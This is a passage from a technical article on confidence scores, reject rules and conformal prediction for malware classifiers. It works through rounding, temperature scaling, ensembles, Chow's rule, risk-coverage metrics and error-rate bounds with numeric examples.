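The researchers prove that energy tracks how probable an input is, but they define that probability from the energy itself. Standard training minimises the negative log probability of the true class, which doesn't change when all the logits rise or fall equally. Training therefore doesn't directly require familiar files to have high energy, and whether they do has to be tested. Energy also can't help a two-class detector with a single output, as many malware detectors have, because that output depends on the difference between two logits and their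 overall level is not available.

Language models used as classifiers can lose information in a similar way. A language model gives a logit to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and a developer can apply softmax to just the two that stand for "harmful" and "harmless". Suppose the probabilities of those two words, over the full vocabulary, are 0.008 and 0.002. After rescaling they become 0.8 and 0.2, as if the model had put all its probability on the two permitted answers. The missing 99% might have gone to a refusal or a request for more information, either of which would be a good reason to send the case to a person. A score based on the original 0.008 would keep that warning. Some commercial providers don't reveal their models' logits, and *API Is Enough* (Su et al., 2024) develops a form of conformal prediction for such models.

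### Rounding and ties

Very confident predictions can have softmax outputs so close to 1 that a computer stores them all as exactly 1. In a two-class problem, a file with a gap of 20 between its logits has a top probability about 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> below 1, and for a file with a gap of 30 the difference is about 9 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds both probabilities to 1, as it does the top probability for any gap above about 17. The limit is about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit.

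Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, came across the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space, and then found that 32 bits were not always enough either. The table shows their results for a vision transformer (a large image classifier) that was 98.8% accurate on photographs of ten kinds of object. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen mistake, with ties counting as half.

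| Precision | Images affected by rounding | Correct prediction ranked above mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92% | 69% |
| 32-bit | 82% | 86% |
| 64-bit | 2% | 95% |

A smaller, less confident network had rounding errors on only 1.5% of the same images at 32 bits, with no visible effect on its ranking. Rounding hurt the better classifier more because its outputs were more extreme.

In an ICE, saturated scores leave the threshold search very few useful thresholds to choose from. Suppose 80% of the benign calibration files have a stored probability of exactly 1. If a new file also has a stored probability of 1, no calibration file is more confident, so its p-value is 1. Any other file predicted benign has a p-value of 0.2 or less. Every threshold between 0.2 and 1 therefore makes the same decisions, and no threshold below 1 can reject a mistake whose probability was rounded to 1.

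The simplest fix is to compute the score from the logits before any rounding happens. For class *y*, the logarithm of the odds is

log(*p*<sub>y</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>y</sub>)) = *z*<sub>y</sub> − log(sum of exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>) over the other classes)

It ranks cases in the same order as the probability but does not bunch up near one. For the two files above, it equals 20 and 30, so an evaluator can use −20 and −30 as their nonconformity scores. Taking the logarithm of the stored probabilities would not distinguish the files, since both are stored as 1, whose logarithm is 0. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before applying softmax, or shrinking them first with temperature scaling.

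Some methods for correcting a classifier's probabilities also produce ties. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, which is why Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against using it for rejection. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it never reverses the order of two cases, though it can give them the same score.

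### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above one makes the outputs more even, and a temperature below one makes them more extreme. For the logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Benign | Adware | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
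| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Developers use temperature scaling to correct overconfidence, for instance when a network is right on only 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.95. The predicted class stays the same at any temperature. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) fit the temperature in the standard way, choosing the value that minimises the negative log probability of the true labels on a validation set.

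In a two-class problem, the top probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/*T*))

where Δ is the gap between the two logits. Whatever the temperature, a larger gap gives a larger probability. Files with gaps of 1 and 3 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95 at a temperature of one, and 0.58 and 0.73 at a temperature of three. The probabilities change but the ranking doesn't, so for a single two-class network scored by minus probability, temperature scaling leaves an ICE's p-values as they were. It can only help by preventing rounding.

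With three or more classes, the ranking can change. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs:

| Logits | Top probability at *T* = 1 | Top probability at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The input in the top row ranks as more trustworthy than the one in the bottom row at a temperature of one but less trustworthy at three, with the switch at about 1.7. At low temperatures, the ranking depends almost entirely on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, which is 1 for the top row and only 0.1 for the bottom one. At high temperatures, it depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits, which is 0.67 for the top row and 1.03 for the bottom one, where a third logit far below the other two lowers the average.

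Sources disagree about how often this matters. Rabanser and Papernot argue that two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, so scaling can reorder only a "vanishingly small" subset of inputs. This argument seems too strong, because two inputs can change places if the temperature at which their confidences are equal lies anywhere between the old temperature and the new one, and many pairs might satisfy that. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson, warning that researchers could make a softmax-based score look better or worse just by rescaling the logits, without changing the classifier's accuracy. Both views are compatible with the fact that scaling adds no new information about an input and only changes how much weight the lower-ranked classes get.

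### Scores from hidden layers

The hidden layers produce lists of numbers that describe the input in more detail than a few logits can. A score computed from these lists can compare a new case directly with past examples.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the training examples closest to the new case in each layer of the network. The nonconformity score for a class is the number of those neighbours, over all layers, that belong to other classes. Suppose a network with three hidden layers predicts that a file is benign, and the method finds five neighbours per layer. If one neighbour in the first layer, three in the second and four in the third are malicious, the score is 8 out of a possible 15. That score would make the file look unusual for a benign one even if its softmax output were 0.99. The method is slower than using the softmax probability because it has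 to store the hidden-layer values of the training set and search them for every new case.

Counting labels doesn't measure distance, though. A new kind of file still has five nearest neighbours in each layer, and if all of them happen to be benign, its score is zero however far away they are. Distance-based scores avoid this problem. Jaeger and colleagues tested one that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the average example, relative to how much the examples vary in each direction.

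Barbero and colleagues illustrate another option, which is to train an SVM to separate the classes using the last hidden layer's values. The network still makes the prediction, and the SVM only supplies the nonconformity score, which falls as the SVM's confidence rises. Their SVM uses a radial kernel, a measure of similarity that falls towards zero with distance. For a file far from all the training examples, every similarity is close to zero, so the SVM's output settles at a constant, whereas a network's logits can keep growing with distance. The constant may still favour one class, so such a file won't necessarily get a score that indicates uncertainty.

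All these methods depend on the hidden layers responding to whatever is new about a file. Training favors keeping only the differences that help distinguish the known classes, so a new kind of malware can look benign in the hidden layers even if its original features are unusual.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. They should agree on familiar files, where the training data left little room for different answers, and may disagree elsewhere. Yumlembam and colleagues use three measures of this uncertainty as nonconformity scores in an ICE. All three are based on entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally probable:

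*H*(*p*) = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> log *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>K</sub> log *p*<sub>K</sub>)

For *M* networks with outputs *p*<sup>(1)</sup> to *p*<sup>(M)</sup>, whose average is *p̄*, the measures are

expected entropy = (*H*(*p*<sup>(1)</sup>) + … + *H*(*p*<sup>(M)</sup>)) / *M*

entropy of the mean = *H*(*p̄*)

knowledge uncertainty = entropy of the mean − expected entropy

Consider two networks and three files, with the probabilities that each network gives to "malware".

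| File | Network 1 | Network 2 | Mean | Expected entropy | Entropy of the mean | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.285 | 0.673 | 0.388 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The networks all give ambiguous predictions for file A, while their predictions for file B conflict. The mean probability is 0.60 for both files, so the entropy of the mean is also the same and doesn't distinguish them. Expected entropy is highest for A and fairly low for B, because each network's prediction is more confident for B. Knowledge uncertainty is highest for B, but it is the same for the ambiguous file A and the clear-cut file C. An evaluator that used knowledge uncertainty alone would accept ambiguous predictions whenever the networks agreed.

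With two classes, the entropy of the mean ranks new files within each predicted class exactly as the mean probability would, because entropy falls steadily as the probability of the predicted class rises from 0.5 to 1. If the entropy works better than a single network's probability, the benefit comes from averaging several networks.

Entropy also has a drawback in a conformal evaluator, because it ignores which class is being tested. If the ensemble gives a malicious calibration file a malware probability of 0.01, the file's entropy is as low as that of a file correctly given 0.99. With the negative of the malware probability as the score, the same file would rank among the most unusual examples of malware. Entropy also makes conformal confidence meaningless. A file the ensemble classifies with near certainty has low entropy whichever class the evaluator considers, so it gets a high p-value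 for both classes and therefore low conformal confidence.

Temperature can affect an ensemble's ranking even with two classes, because it changes each network's probabilities before they are averaged. Suppose that for one file, the logit gap in favour of malware is 6 in one network and −1 in the other, while for a second file it is 0.6 in both. At a temperature of one, the mean probability of malware is 0.63 for the first file and 0.65 for the second. At a temperature of three, the means are 0.65 and 0.55, so the order reverses.

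An ensemble of ten networks needs roughly ten times the computation of one, both in training and in use. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by training one network and running it repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off. Jaeger and colleagues used 50 runs for each case, so the method saves computation in training but not in use.

A prior network reduces both by using a single network to describe a whole range of possible probabilities. For two classes, it outputs two positive numbers. Their proportions give the mean probability, and a larger total means that the networks in an imagined ensemble would agree more closely. With outputs of 60 and 40, nearly all the imagined networks would give a probability close to 0.6, as with file A. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same mean, but most of the imagined networks would give probabilities near 0 or 1, as with file B. Expected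 entropy is about 0.67 for the first pair of outputs and 0.37 for the second.

A prior network needs training examples of unfamiliar files to learn when to produce small totals, but nobody has a representative collection of future malware. Yumlembam and colleagues made substitutes by slightly altering the features of known files until a trained network misclassified them. They say this puts the altered files close to the boundary between malicious and benign. A prior network trained on them may learn to produce small totals near that boundary without learning anything about files far from it, where softmax outputs are most misleading.

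## Mathematical results on coverage and error

A confidence score ranks predictions, but a service must still choose the lowest score at which it will accept a prediction without human review. A short calculation gives this cutoff if the service knows what mistakes and reviews cost and how likely each prediction is to be right.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong prediction costs 50, a review costs 5 and a correct prediction costs nothing. If the classifier has probability *p* of being right about a file, accepting its prediction costs 50 × (1 − *p*) on average. Review is cheaper when

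50 × (1 − *p*) > 5, which means *p* < 0.90

Under Chow's rule, the classifier should reject when *p*, the probability of the predicted class, is less than 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error). If an error costs 50 and a review costs 5, the threshold is 0.90. Accepting a prediction with a probability of 0.80 then costs 10 on average, twice the price of a review, while accepting one with a probability of 0.95 costs 2.50. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a review is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error.

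The two kinds of error often cause different losses. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general version, in which the classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss and rejects if that loss exceeds the loss from a review. Suppose the loss is 50 for a missed infection, 10 for blocking a legitimate program and still 5 for a review. The classifier should then call a file harmless if its probability of being malware is below 0.10, call it harmful if the probability is above 0.50, and send everything in between to a person. A "harmful" prediction needs much less certainty than a "harmless" one, which is a reason to give each class its own threshold.

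Chow's rule assumes that every review has the same cost. If a review costs 5, an error costs 50, and the reviewer is wrong about 5% of cases, the true cost of a review is 5 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.50, and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Reviewers may also do worse on files on which the classifier has low confidence. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of rejection varies by case, but someone has to estimate that cost for every file. This version still omits crowding, where each extra deferral makes the reviewer slower or more careless with the others.

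The rule also assumes that *p* is the true probability, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to know in practice. If a classifier is right on only 80% of the files it gives a probability of 0.95, Chow's rule accepts those predictions at an average cost of 10, although a review costs 5. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. Fumera's group proposed using several thresholds, related to the classes, instead of one.

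The estimates don't have to be exact, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. With a threshold of 0.90, true probabilities of 0.92 and 0.99 lead to the same decision.

Many services can't express a missed infection and an hour of an analyst's time in the same units. They can set a maximum selective risk and accept as many predictions as possible, or set the coverage and minimise the risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches, like explicit costs, lead to a rule that accepts a prediction if its own expected loss is below a cut-off and, if necessary, decides cases exactly at the cut-off at random. The cut-off can be higher than the maximum selective risk. If half of all predictions have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other half have a 7% chance,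 a service with a 4% maximum can accept them all, because the average is 4%.

### Measuring a whole ranking

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. Risk usually, but not always, falls as the threshold rises. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if, for every increase, the newly rejected predictions are no more accurate on average than those still accepted. The proof uses the fact that accuracy before the increase is a weighted average of the accuracies of these two groups. The ten-file example violates this condition when the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.90.

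To compare rankings without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, compute it by accepting the most confident prediction, then the top two, and so on, and averaging the selective risks. For the ten files, with mistakes at ranks 5 and 9, this gives

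(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 2/9 + 2/10) / 10 = 0.106

A random ranking would average 0.20, the scanner's overall error rate. A perfect ranking would put the mistakes at ranks 9 and 10, for an AURC of 0.031. The excess AURC, or E-AURC, is the difference between the actual and perfect values, here 0.075. For a large test set and an overall error rate *r*, the perfect ranking's AURC is approximately

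*r* + (1 − *r*) × ln(1 − *r*)

Subtracting it is meant to separate the quality of the ranking from the classifier's accuracy, but *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* notes that E-AURC still depends heavily on the error rate. A classifier that ranks its predictions at random has an E-AURC of about 0.095 if it is 90% accurate and about 0.010 if it is 99% accurate. A normalised version divides E-AURC by the value for a random ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The ten-file ranking scores 0.44 on this scale.

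AURC also weights confident mistakes heavily, because a mistake near the top of the ranking raises the selective risk at nearly every coverage, including those where the classifier accepts very few predictions. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that a mistake with a higher confidence score than a share *G* of all predictions has weight −ln(1 − *G*), which grows without limit as *G* approaches one.

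Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose an alternative, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). At each threshold, the curve's value is the number of accepted mistakes divided by the number of all cases, instead of the number of accepted cases, so a mistake's weight is *G*.

| Share of predictions with lower confidence (*G*) | Weight of a mistake in AURC | Weight of a mistake in AUGRC |
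|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.999 |

AUGRC is the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is a mistake and has the higher confidence score. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and ranking predictions at random gives an AUGRC of half the error rate. The probability that either of the two predictions is a mistake with the higher score, which is how Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC, is twice as large.

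AURC and AUGRC can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose two classifiers each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident. Classifier A is wrong at ranks 1 and 10, and classifier B at ranks 4, 5 and 6. B is less accurate and also ranks its predictions worse, placing a correct prediction above a mistake 43% of the time, against 50% for A. Yet B has the better (lower) AURC, 0.259 against 0.303, because A's most confident prediction is wrong. A has the better AUGRC, 0.11 against 0.18.

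AURC ranks B above A, which makes sense for a service that can accept only the top three predictions, since B gets all of them right and A gets one wrong. This ranking makes less sense for malware detection at high coverage, especially as the labels are partly guesswork. The most confident "mistakes" may be correct predictions on mislabelled test examples. Traub and colleagues found that the confident mistakes that contributed most to AURC on a set of small photographs were ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. When measures disagree like this, the risk-coverage curve itself is more informative, particularly near the service's intended coverage.

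### The perfect ranking and the gap below it

The best possible ordering for a classifier that is 90% accurate accepts all its correct predictions before any of its mistakes. It then makes no errors up to 90% coverage. The remaining predictions are all mistakes, so above 90% coverage, accuracy on the accepted predictions is 0.9/*c* at coverage *c*. This is 94.7% at 95% coverage and 90% at full coverage.

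Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap as the difference between this ideal accuracy and the actual accuracy at a given coverage. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals E-AURC. It may be impossible for any real score to close the gap, because the ideal ranking relies on knowing which classifications were wrong. If every file has exactly a 90% chance of being classified correctly, no score can pick out the mistakes better than random guessing, and accuracy stays at 90% whatever the coverage.

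Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

gap ≤ label noise + model limits + ranking error + sampling noise + training and shift

Let *q* be the probability that the classifier is right about a case, and *m* the probability that the best possible classifier using the same features would be right.

- Label noise is the average of 1 − *m* over the accepted cases. It covers files whose features don't settle whether they are harmful.
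- Model limits are the average of *m* − *q* over the accepted cases, the errors that a better classifier would have avoided.
- Ranking error compares the average *q* of the accepted cases with the highest average that any selection of the same size could reach.
- Sampling noise comes from measuring accuracy on a finite test set of *n* cases. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many labelled examples.
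- The last term covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

The definition above corrects the published formula for model limits, which doesn't match its description in words. The published formula uses the probability that the case belongs to class 1 instead of *m*. If a scanner labels every file harmful (class 1), that formula gives zero no matter how often the scanner is wrong, and the inequality can then fail.

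The terms can also count the same errors twice. Suppose the best classifier is always right on half of all files, which are clear, and right 80% of the time on the other half, which are ambiguous. The scanner matches it on both groups, so it is 90% accurate overall. At 50% coverage, a good score would accept only the clear files, and the scanner would make no mistakes on them. A score that can't tell the groups apart accepts equal numbers from each, so the scanner is right on 90% of accepted files, leaving a gap of 10 percentage points. Label noise among the accepted files is 10 points, and ranking error is another 10. The bound is therefore 20 points, twice the actual gap, because both terms count the errors caused by accepting ambiguous files.

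Rabanser and Papernot describe the bound as an error budget but acknowledge that its terms interact. The bound is more useful as a list of things to check than for measuring how much each one contributes. In the example, a larger network would not help, since the model is already as good as the features allow, but a better score could close the whole gap at 50% coverage. Repeated labelling helps when the labels are wrong, but not when the features are ambiguous.

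Choosing the threshold from a sample introduces sampling noise, even without shift. If a team sets a threshold for 80% coverage on 1,000 examples, the coverage in use will typically differ from 80% by about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. A malware team can't calculate a comparable limit for the effect of shift in advance, because the published bound depends on how different the new data are from the old, and nobody can measure that for files that don't exist yet.

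### Why rescaling leaves the gap unchanged

Correcting a classifier's probabilities can't change its risk-coverage curve if the correction preserves their order. For any strictly increasing function φ, a score *s* is at or above a threshold *t* exactly when φ(*s*) is at or above φ(*t*). At any given coverage, the classifier therefore accepts the same cases and makes the same mistakes.

For example, squaring all ten confidence scores turns 0.91 into 0.83 and 0.88 into 0.77. If the threshold is also squared, from 0.90 to 0.81, the scanner accepts the same five files as before, including the mistake at rank 5. AURC, E-AURC and AUGRC also stay the same.

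Such a correction can still help a service choose a better point on the curve. In the overconfident classifier above, changing 0.95 to 0.80 moves those predictions below Chow's threshold, saving 5 on each one. The service could have reached the same point by raising its threshold, but it wouldn't have known to do so from the uncorrected probabilities.

Two common adjustments, temperature scaling with three or more classes and an ICE's conversion to p-values for each class, do change the order. In the earlier calibration example, a malware prediction with probability 0.80 has a p-value of 0.3, while a benign prediction with probability 0.90 has a p-value of 0.2, so the conversion moves the benign prediction below the malware one. The new ranking could be better or worse, depending on which class's predictions are more often wrong at those scores.

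Reducing ranking error reliably requires a score that uses information the original one lacks, such as disagreement within an ensemble or values from the hidden layers. Rabanser and Papernot suggest checking for room for improvement by training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If it identifies them better than the confidence score does, the current ranking misses useful information. A negative result is less informative, because the second model may just be too weak.

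### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that gives 1% errors on labelled examples may give more on new ones, because the labelled examples may by chance be easier than usual. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a procedure that accounts for this. The user chooses a target error rate and a small probability δ of missing it, and the procedure searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ. It works with any classifier and any confidence score, though it rejects more cases if the score is poor. It needs labelled examples that the classifier wasn't trained on, drawn independently from the same source as the cases in use.

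Suppose a threshold fixed in advance accepts 1,000 of the labelled examples, and 10 of those predictions are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%. A slightly higher true rate could easily produce only 10 mistakes, but a much higher one probably would not. The upper bound *b* is the rate at which 10 mistakes or fewer would occur with probability exactly δ. For *k* mistakes among *n* accepted predictions, it solves

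Σ<sub>j=0…k</sub> C(*n*, *j*) *b*<sup>j</sup> (1 − *b*)<sup>n−j</sup> = δ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*. With δ at 0.05, *b* is about 1.7%. At that rate, the expected number of mistakes is 17, and a sample has only a 5% chance of containing 10 or fewer. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which uses it for image classification, gives an equivalent form that most statistics software can compute directly, the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*) distribution.

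The procedure finds its threshold by binary search:

1. Sort the *m* labelled examples by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle example, count the accepted predictions and the mistakes among them, and compute the bound.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway through the less confident examples. Otherwise, try a higher one.
4. Keep halving the remaining range, for log<sub>2</sub> *m* steps, rounded up.

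Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. The usual correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. With 2,000 labelled examples, the binary search takes 11 steps, so each bound must use δ = 0.05/11, or about 0.0045.

| Thresholds covered by the correction | δ for each threshold | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 0.05 | 1.7% |
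| 11, binary search | 0.0045 | 2.1% |
| 2,000, every possible threshold | 0.000025 | 3.0% |

With a target of 2%, only the threshold fixed in advance would pass.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch treats all the thresholds in the search as fixed, although each choice depends on the mistakes counted so far. This is harmless if the true selective risk never falls as coverage grows. In that case, if a safe threshold fails the test by mistake, the search only moves to stricter thresholds, which are also safe. A bad result therefore requires a false pass on one particular path of at most 11 thresholds, and the correction covers that path. If the true risk curve rises and falls, as it does in the ten-file example, this argument no longer works, and correcting for every possible threshold is safer. The pseudocode also returns the last threshold tried, even if it failed the test. An implementation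 should return the last one that passed.

Newer work avoids the adaptive search. *ShiftGuard* fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, corrects for testing all of them, and, from those that meet the target, picks the one that accepts the most calibration examples. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar method and an alternative that chooses the threshold on one set of examples and tests it once on another. The alternative needs no correction but leaves fewer examples for each step. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) adapts conformal methods to risk curves that go up and down. The 2017 procedure is still used, for instance in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

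Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated detectors with 200 calibration examples and a 5% limit on selective risk. When they chose the lowest threshold whose observed error rate was within the limit, without a confidence bound, the error rate on new data exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, corrected for all 200 possible thresholds, they saw no such failures, but the rule accepted fewer than 1% of cases on average. Even with no mistakes, it needed 149 accepted examples to certify a 5% error rate at the study's δ of 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality, a looser bound, would have needed 1,520.

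Barbero and colleagues' search for ICE thresholds also has no guaranteed error rate, and they don't claim one. The F1 score it reaches on the calibration set will tend to overstate performance on new files, even without drift. A team that wanted a guarantee could test the chosen thresholds on a fresh set of labelled files.

Correcting for chance does not protect against a change in the data. Zhou and Wang ran another simulation with six groups of cases that differed in difficulty and how common errors were. When all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data, the Clopper–Pearson rule never exceeded a 10% limit in 100 trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded the limit in 27 of 100 trials, although the guarantee allowed for only 10 such trials.

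The failures depended on which groups were missing from calibration. In a test on real and AI-generated images with a 20% limit, Zhou and Wang held out three of seven generators at a time. The rule never failed when the held-out three included at most one of the three hardest generators, failed in 21% of runs when they included two, and failed every time when they included all three. A new malware family could cause the same problem if it is harder for the scanner than the families in the calibration set.

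Another option is to set a separate threshold for each calibration group and use the strictest. In the six-group simulation, this reduced failures at the 10% limit from 27 in 100 to 1 in 100, but it also reduced coverage from 62% to 2%. It still offers no guarantee for a group harder than any in the calibration data.

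## What conformal guarantees promise about accepted predictions

Conformal prediction, which produces an ICE's p-values, has a proven error rate for any classifier and any nonconformity score, but that rate applies to sets of possible labels. When a service accepts some predictions and defers the rest, the relevant error rate is the one among the accepted predictions, which can be higher.

### The guarantee and its proof

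A conformal predictor computes a p-value for every class and outputs the set of classes whose p-values are above ε, an error rate the user chooses. If the data are exchangeable, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. Barbero and colleagues write "no more than" instead of "at least", which reverses the guarantee. Statisticians call this property marginal coverage. It does not measure the share of predictions a classifier accepts.

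The proof depends only on ranks. Suppose there are 19 calibration examples and one new file, which is scored using its true label. If the 20 files are exchangeable, the new file's score is equally likely to have any rank from strangest to least strange. The corrected p-value is 1/20 if the score is the strangest and 2/20 if it is the second strangest. With ε at 10%, the prediction set leaves out the true label only in these two cases, which have a combined probability of 2/20, or 10%.

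With *n* calibration examples, the true label is missing from the prediction set only if the new score is among the ε(*n* + 1) strangest (rounded down), which happens with probability at most ε. Tied scores can only raise the p-value, so they make errors rarer.

This argument requires a calibration set kept out of training, but it doesn't require a good classifier. However, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a poor classifier may produce sets too large to be useful.

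The probability is also an average over all cases. Suppose 10% of files are malicious, and the sets contain the true label for every harmless file but only half of the malicious ones. The sets then contain the true label 95% of the time, which satisfies a 5% error rate. Computing p-values separately for each class, as an ICE does, prevents this imbalance because the guarantee then holds within each true class.

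### From sets to a reject rule

With two classes, a set can contain one label, both or neither. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn this into a reject rule that accepts single-label sets, rejects empty sets as novel and rejects two-label sets as ambiguous. The file that the earlier example called malware with probability 0.80 has corrected p-values of 0.36 for malware and 0.09 for benign. Its treatment depends on ε:

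| ε | Labels in the set | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | malware, benign | reject as ambiguous |
| 0.10 | malware | accept |
| 0.40 | none | reject as novel |

The rule accepts a prediction when ε is below the larger p-value but not below the smaller one.

The names for the two kinds of rejection can mislead, since the same file can be "ambiguous" at one ε and "novel" at another. When the score is minus the class probability, the set includes malware if its probability is at least some threshold *a*, and benign if its probability is at least some threshold *b*. If *a* + *b* is more than 1, no file can receive both labels, and otherwise no file can receive neither. So at any given ε, all the rejected files lie in one band between the classes and have the same name.

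The names make more sense when the score is based on distance. In one experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used the distance to the nearest example of the same class. With this score, a file far from all the examples has low p-values for both classes, so its prediction set is empty. A file in a region where the classes overlap is close to examples of both, so its set contains both labels.

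### The error rate among single-label sets

Suppose a binary detector processes 1,000 files with ε at 5% and outputs 600 single-label sets, 400 two-label sets and no empty ones. About 50 sets will leave out the true label. A two-label set can't leave out the true label, so all of these mistakes are among the 600 accepted predictions, and the selective risk is about 50/600, or 8.3%.

An empty set, on the other hand, is always wrong. The overall error rate is therefore

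ε = P(empty) × 1 + P(single) × (error rate of single-label sets) + P(both) × 0

which rearranges to

error rate of single-label sets = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single)

If 20 of the two-label sets had been empty instead, they would have accounted for 20 of the 50 errors, and the selective risk would have been 30/600, or 5%.

The formula is exact in the online setting, where each case's true label arrives before the next prediction and the case joins the comparison examples. Exactness also requires smoothed p-values, which break ties at random. With unsmoothed p-values, the overall error rate may be lower than ε, so the formula gives an upper limit.

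A team can estimate this error rate without any new labels. With *n* predictions, *e* empty sets and *s* single-label sets, the estimate is (*n*ε − *e*)/*s*. Computing it for every ε shows which combinations of error and rejection rates are available. On a small dataset of chemicals, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues got single-label sets for at most about 40% of cases at any ε, so the rule always rejected at least about 60%. Sometimes two values of ε gave the same rejection rate but different error rates, and the smaller ε was better. The estimates became noisy at large ε, where there were many empty sets and few single-label ones.

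Drift can make the estimated selective risk fall when it should rise. Suppose 45 of the 1,000 files are so unusual that they get empty sets, while 600 still get single labels. The formula subtracts the 45 empty sets from the 50 sets expected to be wrong, which gives an estimate of 5/600, or 0.8%. But after a shift, many more than 50 sets could be wrong. If more than 50 sets are empty, the estimate becomes negative, which at least makes the problem visible.

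At a fixed ε with no empty sets, the selective risk falls as single-label sets become more common. It would be 6.3% if the detector gave 80% of files a single label instead of 60%. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a nonconformity score for this purpose, which balances the frequency of single-label sets against average set size while keeping the conformal guarantee. With three or more classes, a set of several labels can also miss the true label, so the formula for single-label sets gives only an upper limit on the selective risk. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest building a separate two-class model for each class.

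None of this limits the error rate for a particular predicted label. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are malicious, every set has one label, and the error rate is 5% within each true class. The detector flags 95 of the malicious files along with 495 harmless ones, so 84% of its "malicious" predictions are wrong, even though the selective risk is 5%. A team can estimate separate error rates for groups it can recognise before knowing the label, such as file types, but not for true classes, because it doesn't know how many of the empty sets belong to malicious files.

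### Correcting for a fixed calibration set

Most services calibrate once and then make many predictions. The 5% error rate is an average over all the calibration sets they might have drawn, and the one they did draw may be unluckily easy. To limit the error rate to ε with probability 1 − δ, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run the predictor at a stricter level:

ε′ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / (2*h*))

where *h* is the number of calibration examples. For a 5% limit with δ at 10%, this gives:

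| Calibration examples | ε′ |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% |
| 100,000 | 4.7% |

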